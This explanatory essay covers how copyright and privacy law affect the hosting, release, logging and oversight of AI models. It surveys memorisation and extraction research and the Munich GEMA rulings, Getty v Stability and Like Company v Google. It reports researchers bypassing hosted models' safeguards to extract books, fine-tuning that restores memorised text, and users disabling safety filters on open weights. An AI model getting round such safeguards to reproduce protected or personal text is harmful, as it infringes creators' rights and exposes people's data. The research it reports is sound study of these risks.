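# How copyright and privacy law shape the deployment and oversight of AI models

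## How a deployed AI model works and where the law touches it

Copyright law gives authors, musicians, publishers and other creators control over who copies and distributes their work. Privacy law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Europe's main privacy statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Legislators wrote both bodies of law for purposes other than AI safety, but a company that builds a large AI model has to comply with both. To do so, it must decide whether to keep the model on its own servers or release it to the public as a file, what to check replies for, how long to store conversations, and whether to alter the model after training. These decisions also affect safety, so copyright and privacy law may influence how people oversee AI and who gets to do it.

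Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who serves as a legal adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives a reason for doubt. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, on the first generative AI case to reach that court, Szpunar (2026) wrote that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of what the development of AI brings with it. That is surely right as a statement of what copyright is for, but copyright rules can also have side effects. If a rule about song lyrics leads a company to keep a model private, the rule also determines whether a university group can open that model up and study it, even if the judge in the lyrics case never thought about the university.

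### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot app to summarize this morning's article about the mayor's resignation. The app uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers and which people reach through an app or a programming interface (API). The app sends the message to those servers with an account identifier and a timestamp.

Before the model processes the message, a safety classifier scores it for signs of dangerous or abusive use. The classifier is also a model, usually a smaller one. A question about a mayor scores near zero and passes. A request for help with growing a pathogen might score high enough that the provider's software refuses it or sends it on to stricter checks.

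This request needs recent news, so the service searches the web, fetches the article and gives the model its text along with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on Szpunar's opinion, describes Google's Gemini chatbot as working this way when it answers questions about current events.

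The next part is the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The server does not look up a stored copy of a training document during this process, but training can encode particular texts, images or music in the weights well enough that the model can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation. Getting such material out in the model's replies is called extraction. Hong, who covered the hearing in the Gemini case for Courthouse News, reports that Google's lawyer described a model that "constructs text probabilistically" and conceded that such systems cannot completely rule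 out reproducing existing text.

The draft reply now goes through an output filter, which blocks or changes the draft if it matches protected text or names a protected person. A second safety classifier may score the draft at the same point. The two checks look for different things, so a filter that catches a verse from a famous song isn't designed to catch instructions for a weapon.

The provider logs the prompt and the reply, often with the classifier scores. Later, software and staff search the logs for misuse and faulty model behaviour. This review can catch patterns that no check on a single message can, such as one account spreading a dangerous project over two hundred harmless-looking questions, or fifty accounts trying the same trick to get round the model's refusals. When reviewers find a problem, the provider can close an account, adjust a classifier or replace the model for every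 user at once.

### The same model on the user's own machine

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own computer or a rented server. The calculation in the middle of the path stays the same, and the model gives much the same answer to the mayor question if the user supplies the article.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the input check, the output filter and the log do not come with them, because those were separate programs on the provider's machines. Users can install substitutes, such as the safety classifiers some developers publish, but they can also switch them off. The developer receives no record of use to review. The weights keep whatever behavior training gave them, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but a user with some technical skill can weaken that with a little further training. The developer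 can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one, and people who saved the old version can keep running it.

Providers lose control of a model when they release its weights, but researchers gain ways to study it. A researcher who holds the weights can trace the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what changes, run millions of test prompts without an account that the provider could suspend, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Few providers allow this through an API. Users who run the model on their own machines also gain privacy, because their questions never leave those machines.

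Some deployments combine features of hosted and downloaded models. A company can download an open-weight model and host it for its own customers, in which case that company holds the logs. A provider can also sell access to a hosted model under zero data retention, a contract term under which it does not store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. Zero data retention prevents most later review, even though the model is hosted. It is therefore useful to describe a model's deployment architecture, which covers where the weights sit, what checks surround them, what the provider records and what it can change after release. Oversight, the ability of a developer, an authority or an outside researcher to see what a model does and correct it, depends on all of these.

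### What copyright covers

The first relevant right is reproduction, the right to make copies. EU law defines it very broadly. The 2001 directive that Szpunar sets out covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". A company that copies protected works while assembling training data therefore needs either permission or an exception. However, copyright does not protect facts. Anyone may report that a mayor resigned, but copyright protects the sentences a journalist wrote about it.

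A separate right covers communication to the public, which includes making a work available so that people can access it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them", in the directive's words. Posting a file on a website is the clearest example. US law covers similar acts through the rights of distribution, performance and display.

AI copyright disputes depend largely on exceptions to copyright, which are structured differently in the US and Europe. Fair use, the US defence, permits some copying without a licence. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), technology companies argue that their systems transform the material into something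 new, while copyright owners argue that the companies use it to generate competing content. Because a judge weighs the factors only after someone has sued, a developer has to choose its training data and architecture without knowing how a court would rule.

The EU's text and data mining exception is closer to a rule that a company can check in advance. The 2019 directive that created it defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". A company may copy works for that purpose if it has lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. (Research organisations have a separate exception, without the opt-out.) According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar thinks that training a language model generally falls under the exception. He offers this as advice on a question that he considers hypothetical in the case before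 him. Even if the Court agrees, the exception covers only copying the works, not communicating them to the public, so it is little help to a developer whose chatbot outputs them.

### What the GDPR covers

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is not secret or sensitive. The mayor's resignation counts, and so does the log entry recording that a particular account asked about it. Any organisation that collects, stores or uses such data needs one of the six legal bases listed in the regulation. Consent is the best known, but AI companies often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purpose against the interests of the people concerned.

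Even with a legal basis, an organisation may handle only the data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Safety reviewers would like to keep complete records for a long time, because nobody can say in advance which conversations will matter. Both principles are in tension with this, but neither forbids monitoring. Preventing misuse can itself be a legitimate purpose, and the argument is then over how much data that purpose requires and for how long.

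People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but the organisation may refuse if, for example, another law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. An engineer can erase a person's data from a log with a routine database operation. This doesn't work for a trained model, because what it has learned about a person isn't stored in a single entry.

### Where each rule applies

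Put onto the path of the request, the two bodies of law land in different places.

| Place on the path | Copyright | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Training copies | Reproduction, unless fair use or the mining exception applies | Legal basis and minimisation for personal data in the collected text |
| Weights | Reproduction, if they contain memorised works; communication to the public, if the developer also publishes them | Legal basis and erasure, if they contain personal data |
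| Pages fetched from the web | Reproduction, with the manner of access mattering too | Legal basis for personal data on the page |
| Outputs | Reproduction and communication to the public, if the reply repeats protected expression | Legal basis and accuracy of what the reply states about people |
| Logs | Mainly their value as evidence in lawsuits | Legal basis, minimisation, storage limitation and erasure |

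The weights are the most contested part of a deployed model. If they contain copies of works, publishing them looks like publishing the works, while keeping them on a server is easier to defend. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) records that by February 2026 a Munich court had found memorised lyrics in a model. It also records that a London court, with no such evidence before it, had declined to call a model an infringing copy.

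Safety classifiers barely appear in the table because neither copyright law nor the GDPR was written to require a check for dangerous requests. The GDPR does apply to a classifier's scores once a provider links them to an account.

### From a ruling to a change in oversight

These laws affect oversight only if four things happen in order, and any of them can fail to happen. First, a court or regulator rules on what a company may do. Second, the ruling exposes that company, or others like it, to damages, fines or orders. Third, companies respond by changing their deployment architecture. Fourth, the change alters what somebody can see or correct.

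The effect of a court ruling depends on whom it binds. A ruling by a first-instance court, the one that hears a case first, binds the parties. The court can order a company to pay, stop a practice or preserve records, and the company must obey unless it wins a stay or an appeal. The ruling has much less influence on other cases. In the US federal system, district court decisions never bind another court (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025, *Which Court Is Binding?*). Courts of appeals bind the district courts in their own region but not one another, and only the Supreme Court binds all federal courts.

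The first US appeals ruling on AI training went against the legal-research company Ross Intelligence in September 2026. The court sits in Philadelphia, so trial judges in California and New York may find its reasoning persuasive but need not follow it. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once. The court refused a rehearing on 2 December, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court for review.

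In the EU, a national court can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice what EU law means. The answer binds that court and every other national court facing the same issue, so it reaches much further than an American trial ruling. An Advocate General's opinion comes before the answer and isn't binding, but it helps predict what the Court will decide. Foo and Meijer (2025) note in *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute* that the Court usually follows most of its advisers' recommendations.

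Companies may react before the law is settled because so much money is at stake. The US Copyright Act allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the maximum for 100,000 eligible books is $15 billion. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Legal exposure need not change the architecture, though. A company can pay for a licence, settle, or drop the disputed works from its next training run without changing its servers, filters or logs. It may also have chosen its architecture for other reasons. A company that charges for each request, for example, has a reason to host its model whatever courts decide about lyrics. Some legal tests do favour a particular technical response. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if, among other things, it had not taken credible and effective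 measures against them, which would encourage providers to install output filters. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, expects pressure on hosting as well. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards AI that non-European multinationals offer as a service. This prediction needs checking against what companies have done.

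Finally, how a model's architecture affects oversight depends on who is overseeing it. A provider sees the most, because it holds the weights, the logs and its own test results. It wants to stop misuse that would harm users or its reputation. But a log in which the model recites a novel is as useful to the novelist's lawyer as to a safety engineer, so the provider also has a motive not to keep it. Public authorities can demand documents and impose penalties, but their aims differ. For example, a data protection authority may press for early deletion of records that another regulator would need to investigate an accident. Outside researchers have no such powers, so they work with published weights or whatever access a provider sells or grants. They want to be free to publish results that the provider may dislike.

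A single change in how a model is deployed can make oversight easier for one party and harder for another. When a developer stops publishing weights and hosts its models instead, it can log their use and correct them, and authorities have a company to which they can address demands, but researchers can no longer inspect the models' internals. If the hosted service has an output filter, a researcher who tests it for memorised text sees only what the filter lets through and may conclude that the model has memorised little. The provider can switch the filter off and test the model directly.

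## Measuring how much training text a model can reproduce

A provider needs a way to measure what its model has memorised, even with the output filter off. Courts need this measurement too, because the dispute over whether weights contain copies of books depends partly on how much of a book can be extracted from them. Researchers can now measure this precisely for open-weight models, but they have only rough lower limits for hosted models.

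### Why models memorise some texts and not others

During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After one pass over an ordinary paragraph, the model retains little of the exact wording, because billions of other adjustments change the same weights in other ways. If the paragraph appears many times in the training data, the adjustments add up until the model assigns nearly all the probability to the original next token at every step.

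*FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for memorisation research, describes the effect of repetition in training data as the most widely corroborated result in the field. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on data containing duplicates produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

Larger models need fewer exposures to a text before they can reproduce it. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures before it reproduced much of a text, a model with 3 billion about 32, and one with 8 billion about 16. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a much sharper rise in memorisation at larger sizes. After six passes over a set of documents, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of them on average, while Llama 2 70B and Llama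 3.1 70B, two of Meta's open-weight models, had memorised 47% and 67%.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that the total amount a model can memorise is limited and grows in proportion to its number of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that once a model reaches this limit, it memorises less of each item as training data is added. A large model trained on much of the internet will therefore memorise only a small share of it, mostly texts that appear repeatedly. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises, so each model has to be tested. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports large differences between model families and no general rule that more capable models memorise more.

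### The probability of an exact passage

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it reproduces the last 50 (the suffix, about 37 words) exactly. In the older version of the test, the software always picks the most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a test can miss memorised text if it always takes the model's top-ranked token. In one example, the open-weight model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct 37th token second. The test took the top-ranked token, so the output diverged from the original and the passage counted as a failure. Deployed models usually draw at random from the more probable tokens. When Pythia did the same,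 it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability. If the suffix consists of tokens x₁ to x₅₀, the chance p that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix is the product of the token probabilities, each calculated given everything before it:

p = P(x₁ | prefix) × P(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × … × P(x₅₀ | prefix, x₁, …, x₄₉)

Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate p by running the model over the passage once, without generating any text. Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is only about 0.5% even if every token has a probability of 90%. In text the model has never seen, many tokens have probabilities far below 90%.

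Suppose one try produces the passage with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. Then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of about 90.2%, the probability p of reproducing the whole passage in one try is 1/176, or 0.57%. With 176 tries, the chance of at least one copy is about 63%, because some sets of 176 tries produce more than one copy and others produce none. Reaching 95% takes 526 tries. If users send a million prompts containing the prefix, the expected number of copies is about 5,700. A provider could truthfully call such copying rare and still distribute thousands of copies. For personal data, even one success in many tries can do harm, as Hayes and colleagues point out, because a thief looking for a credit card number can check each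 candidate elsewhere.

A high p doesn't prove memorisation if the text was easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by also testing comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the older passages, but the test also flagged 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so shorter matches gave higher rates but weaker evidence of memorisation.

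### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed study of books is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025). They tested 14 models on 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose half the titles at random, and the other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

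For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated p at each position. They counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. This threshold is cautious, since no suffix reached one in a quadrillion in a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also reported coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one suffix above a chosen probability.

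The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
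| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little of most books, but averages don't show the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but practically all of *1984*. Models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

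Reproducing a book in 50-token pieces is different from generating it in one go, because the user must already have at least half the book to type in as prefixes. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. They describe this as an extreme case.

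The 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues distinguishes what a model's weights contain from what a user could realistically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen, and found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A user allowed 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. At a thousand tries a second, extracting some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe. Plaintiffs would cite the 68.5% figure, and defendants would cite the 12.3%. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to focus on how much can be extracted, and to find a copy in a model only where extraction is straightforward.

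### Books in hosted models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four hosted models in August and September 2025, all since superseded. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. For each book, they supplied a short opening passage and asked the model to continue it. If the reply came close to the real text, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused, reached an ending or used up the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the direct request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

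Because Ahmed and colleagues could not see token probabilities, they used a different measure, called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Software lines up the output with the book, finds matching runs of words in the right order, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book. This method may miss some copying but should almost never count a coincidental match as copying.

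These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the requests to continue:

| Hosted model | nv-recall | Longest block (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain. For most other combinations of model and book, the figure was 10% or less. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and usually report its best run. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and more intensive runs recovered more text from it. Its 4.0% measures only what the researchers extracted, and the amount stored in the weights could be far higher.

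Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app, but the paper doesn't establish that the findings were the reason, and companies also retire models because they are old. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

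### Fine-tuning and recall

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell it as a service for hosted models, and anyone with the necessary hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. Fine-tuning can make a chatbot reproduce training text that it would otherwise not produce.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not among the fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores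 a model's access to text it had already memorised.

Their main result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) rejects this figure, mainly because the measure counts any run of five matching words, far fewer than the usual 37, and adds up matches over 100 attempts at every excerpt. The summaries in the prompts may also have leaked some of the book's wording. Cooper, lead author of the open-weight study, accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can expose memorised text.

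Liu and colleagues' own breakdown by length largely supports the first criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book. As for the second criticism, leaked phrases alone probably don't explain the increase, because GPT-4o received the same kind of summaries before fine-tuning and covered only 7.4% of the books on average. A test on books published after the models' training would settle the question. Individual titles still stand out, such as *Coraline*, of which GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% in runs longer than 50 words.

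Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B at several stages. The base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned version reproduced very little, but fine-tuning it restored most of the lost coverage. So an auditor can't conclude that a book is gone from a model's weights just because the finished chatbot doesn't reproduce it.

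### Who can measure it

An outsider can calculate p for every passage of a book if the model's weights are open. Cooper and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments, each pairing one book with one model. The experiments took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three hours each.

Hosted services typically don't give users token probabilities, so an outsider has to send prompts and count how often the model reproduces the text. If the model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage on each try, it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *The Great Gatsby*, a short novel, has around 27,000 overlapping windows of text, so testing all of them this way would take about 80 million prompts. Refusals and filters also distort the count, and the provider may change the model during testing.

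The deployment with more protection against copying is therefore harder to audit. A provider may withhold token probabilities for reasons other than copyright, but this limits outside auditors all the same. Withholding them also skews the public evidence, because a rights holder can measure how much text Meta's Llama models reproduce to a fraction of a percent but can get only a lower limit for a hosted model.

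### Copying in ordinary use

None of the book studies measures how often people receive copied text when they aren't trying to get it. The researchers chose many of the books because they expected models to have memorised them, and they wrote prompts to extract the text. Cooper and colleagues note that there are easier ways to pirate a book than extracting it from a model.

The closest evidence on how much training text models reproduce in everyday use comes from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models on ordinary writing tasks. Between 7% and 15% of their output matched text already on the internet, and rates were similar in two collections of real conversations. Most replies contained little matching text, but a few contained very long stretches. These figures include matching text whether or not it is under copyright,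 and the models date from 2024.

Calculating an average rate for protected works would require knowing how often real users send prompts that lead into memorised passages. The 5,700 copies in the worked example depend on a million people supplying the right prefix, and perhaps only a dozen ever would. Providers that have kept their logs could estimate the true number by checking them against a library of protected works.

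## When model weights count as a copy, and what that means for hosting or releasing them

Researchers can show that a model reproduces most of a novel, but a judge still has to decide whether its weights are legally a copy of that novel. If only the chatbot's replies infringe copyright, the provider can block those replies and keep hosting the model. If the weights also infringe, the provider needs permission even to store the model on a server, and a developer who publishes the weights distributes another copy with every download.

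Courts so far disagree on whether model weights count as a copy. A Munich court has twice found protected works inside a model, while a London court has declined to call a model an infringing copy. The EU's top court may avoid the question in its first generative AI case. Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that no US court had yet faced it.

### Lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. The Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court found unauthorised copies both in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had memorised the lyrics, and in the replies that repeated them. The judges counted the weights as a copy even though they hold the lyrics only as probability values.

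OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The judges accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but they did not extend it to works that end up in the weights. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* summarises their position as allowing training but not memorisation. To rely on the exception, a developer must make sure that training leaves no protected work in the weights, in whole or in part.

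### Melodies in Suno's music generator

The same chamber decided GEMA's second case, against Suno, on 31 July 2026. Suno is a US company whose service turns a short text prompt into a finished song. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA sued over the music alone, so it could enter a song's lyrics and check whether the model generated the tune.

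Conventus Law, a legal news service, reports that GEMA gathered its evidence by entering each song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, with no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It entered 338 prompts in all, repeating each identical prompt between 4 and 176 times.

The judges reasoned that lyrics constrain a melody only a little. Stressed syllables should fall on stressed beats, but a composer could still set the same words to entirely different music. If the output had the original melody, the melody must therefore have come from the model. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six songs, and research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. They treated one matching output per song as sufficient and refused to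 appoint an expert.

Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court distinguished steering prompts, which push the model towards a particular result with suggestive or evaluative instructions, from open-ended prompts, which leave the result to the model. It held that repeating an open-ended prompt does not make it a steering one, because the input, the weights and the probabilities are the same on the 176th try as on the first.

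The judges were right about the probabilities, but repeated attempts also make a chance match more likely. Suppose a model that had never encountered a song had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a recognisable version of its tune. In 176 tries, it would have about a 16% chance of doing so at least once. To control for this, someone could enter the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training, just as often, and count the matches. The judges relied on a note-by-note comparison, and Suno offered no alternative explanation for the resemblance. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", they found that the output followed the original's dramatic structure as well as its melody, which is very hard to attribute to chance. Coincidence is more plausible for a short refrain.

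The judges still had to explain how weights that contain no audio can be a copy of a song. They compared the weights to a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters the information about a picture through the file, and to an MP3, which keeps only what listeners can hear. In the OpenAI case, they had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but they now dropped that requirement and asked what the model had taken from a work rather than how much. Suno objected that a copy needs a stable storage state that someone can locate and play back repeatedly. The judges found that the weights meet this test for anyone with full access to them, and added that the law does not require repeatable playback.

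Suno could not rely on the text and data mining exception for two reasons. It lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had taken them from YouTube by defeating a technical barrier against downloading. The exception also did not cover works fixed in the weights, as in the OpenAI case. The court then went much further, holding that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation. Researchers keep finding memorised text in large models, so a developer would struggle to defend almost any training on unlicensed works before these judges.

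### Suno lost as a host

Suno never published its weights. Users could reach the model only through its service, so the case is a good test of whether hosting protects a provider.

The court found three infringements in Germany. The first was the memorised music in the weights, which were stored on German servers. Suno denied this, but too late for the court to consider the denial. The second was offering the model to the public, and the third was the outputs.

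The judges upheld GEMA's claim that Suno infringed copyright by offering memorised songs to the public. They relied on the broad right of communication to the public, which in their view is not limited to a fixed list of forms. The narrower right of making available applies when people can access a work at a time of their choosing, and the judges did not think a user who might need 176 tries could do that. They found that Suno held the songs ready for retrieval through its interface, and that the infringement was complete once it opened access, whether or not anyone retrieved a song.

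The low success rate did not help Suno with the outputs either, because its service had 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024. If one visitor in a thousand had entered the lyrics of a memorised song, Suno would have received 2,200 such prompts. These would yield about 550 copies at a rate of one match in four, or about 12 at one in 176. The true rate for the song that was hardest to reproduce is uncertain because the estimate rests on a single match, but the court needed only to find that a public existed.

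Suno argued that its users were responsible for what they typed. The judges held Suno directly liable because it had trained the model and ran the infrastructure, which gave it decisive influence over the output from open-ended prompts. According to Conventus Law, other providers might avoid direct liability if their model has memorised nothing, or if protected works appear only after steering prompts. A court would then have to assess the provider as an intermediary, under different and less certain rules. A provider cannot easily plan for this, because it has little control over which songs its model memorises or what people ask for.

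The fourth infringement took place in the US, where Suno had trained its models. German law allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court, so the Munich judges also ruled on the US training. They applied US law and rejected fair use on all four factors. Two California rulings of 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, had favoured developers, but the judges distinguished them because the training material in those cases had never reappeared in the outputs.

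Conventus Law knows of no direct precedent for this part of the injunction. It helps only collecting societies, and only if at least one infringement took place in Germany. Whether an American court would enforce it is unclear. The judges did not decide whether the weights count as copies under US law.

The court held Suno liable for damages, Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* for the newspaper taz. It also ordered the company to disclose the scale of its use, which GEMA will need to know to calculate the damages.

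### The London ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about outputs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, the remaining copyright question was whether Stability was liable for importing, possessing or dealing with an article that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy".

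Under the UK statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Stability's developers had copied Getty's photographs during training, so Getty argued that the model met this definition even if it contained none of them.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that downloading a model can count as importing it, but she did not accept that something can be an infringing copy if it has never contained the work. Cripps' *AI training on trial* quotes her finding that "the model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". Gringras and Righini (2025) concluded in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training abroad face little legal threat in the UK, at least until an appeal court rules otherwise.

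The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The UK law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs or amounted to a copy of them. GEMA did make that argument about the model in its case, and brought outputs to support it. Nobody has yet asked an English court to rule on a model with proven memorisation, and such a claim might succeed even if Getty's theory fails.

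Getty's theory could still succeed on appeal. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her view that the appeal has "a real prospect of success" and concerns a pure question of law. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

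### A question the EU's top court may not answer

A ruling from the Court of Justice could settle for every EU country whether model weights count as a copy. *Like Company v Google* looked like the opportunity for such a ruling. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over Gemini's use of its news articles, and two of the four questions the Hungarian court referred concerned training.

Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 not to answer those two questions. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relies on a press publishers' right that covers only online uses of their publications, and he does not consider training an online use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles themselves.

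Szpunar discusses training anyway, in case the Court disagrees with him. He thinks training "involves acts of reproduction", and he examines the copying before and during training separately from the trained model itself. He also argues that the text and data mining exception can apply to training without breaching the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. But he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

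If the Court follows his advice, it will decide the case on what Gemini does with web pages, and its judgment will not bind anyone on whether weights count as a copy. His opinion could still influence the German appeals. The view that the exception generally permits training is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's statement that no exception applies if memorisation is unavoidable.

### The US and the functional test

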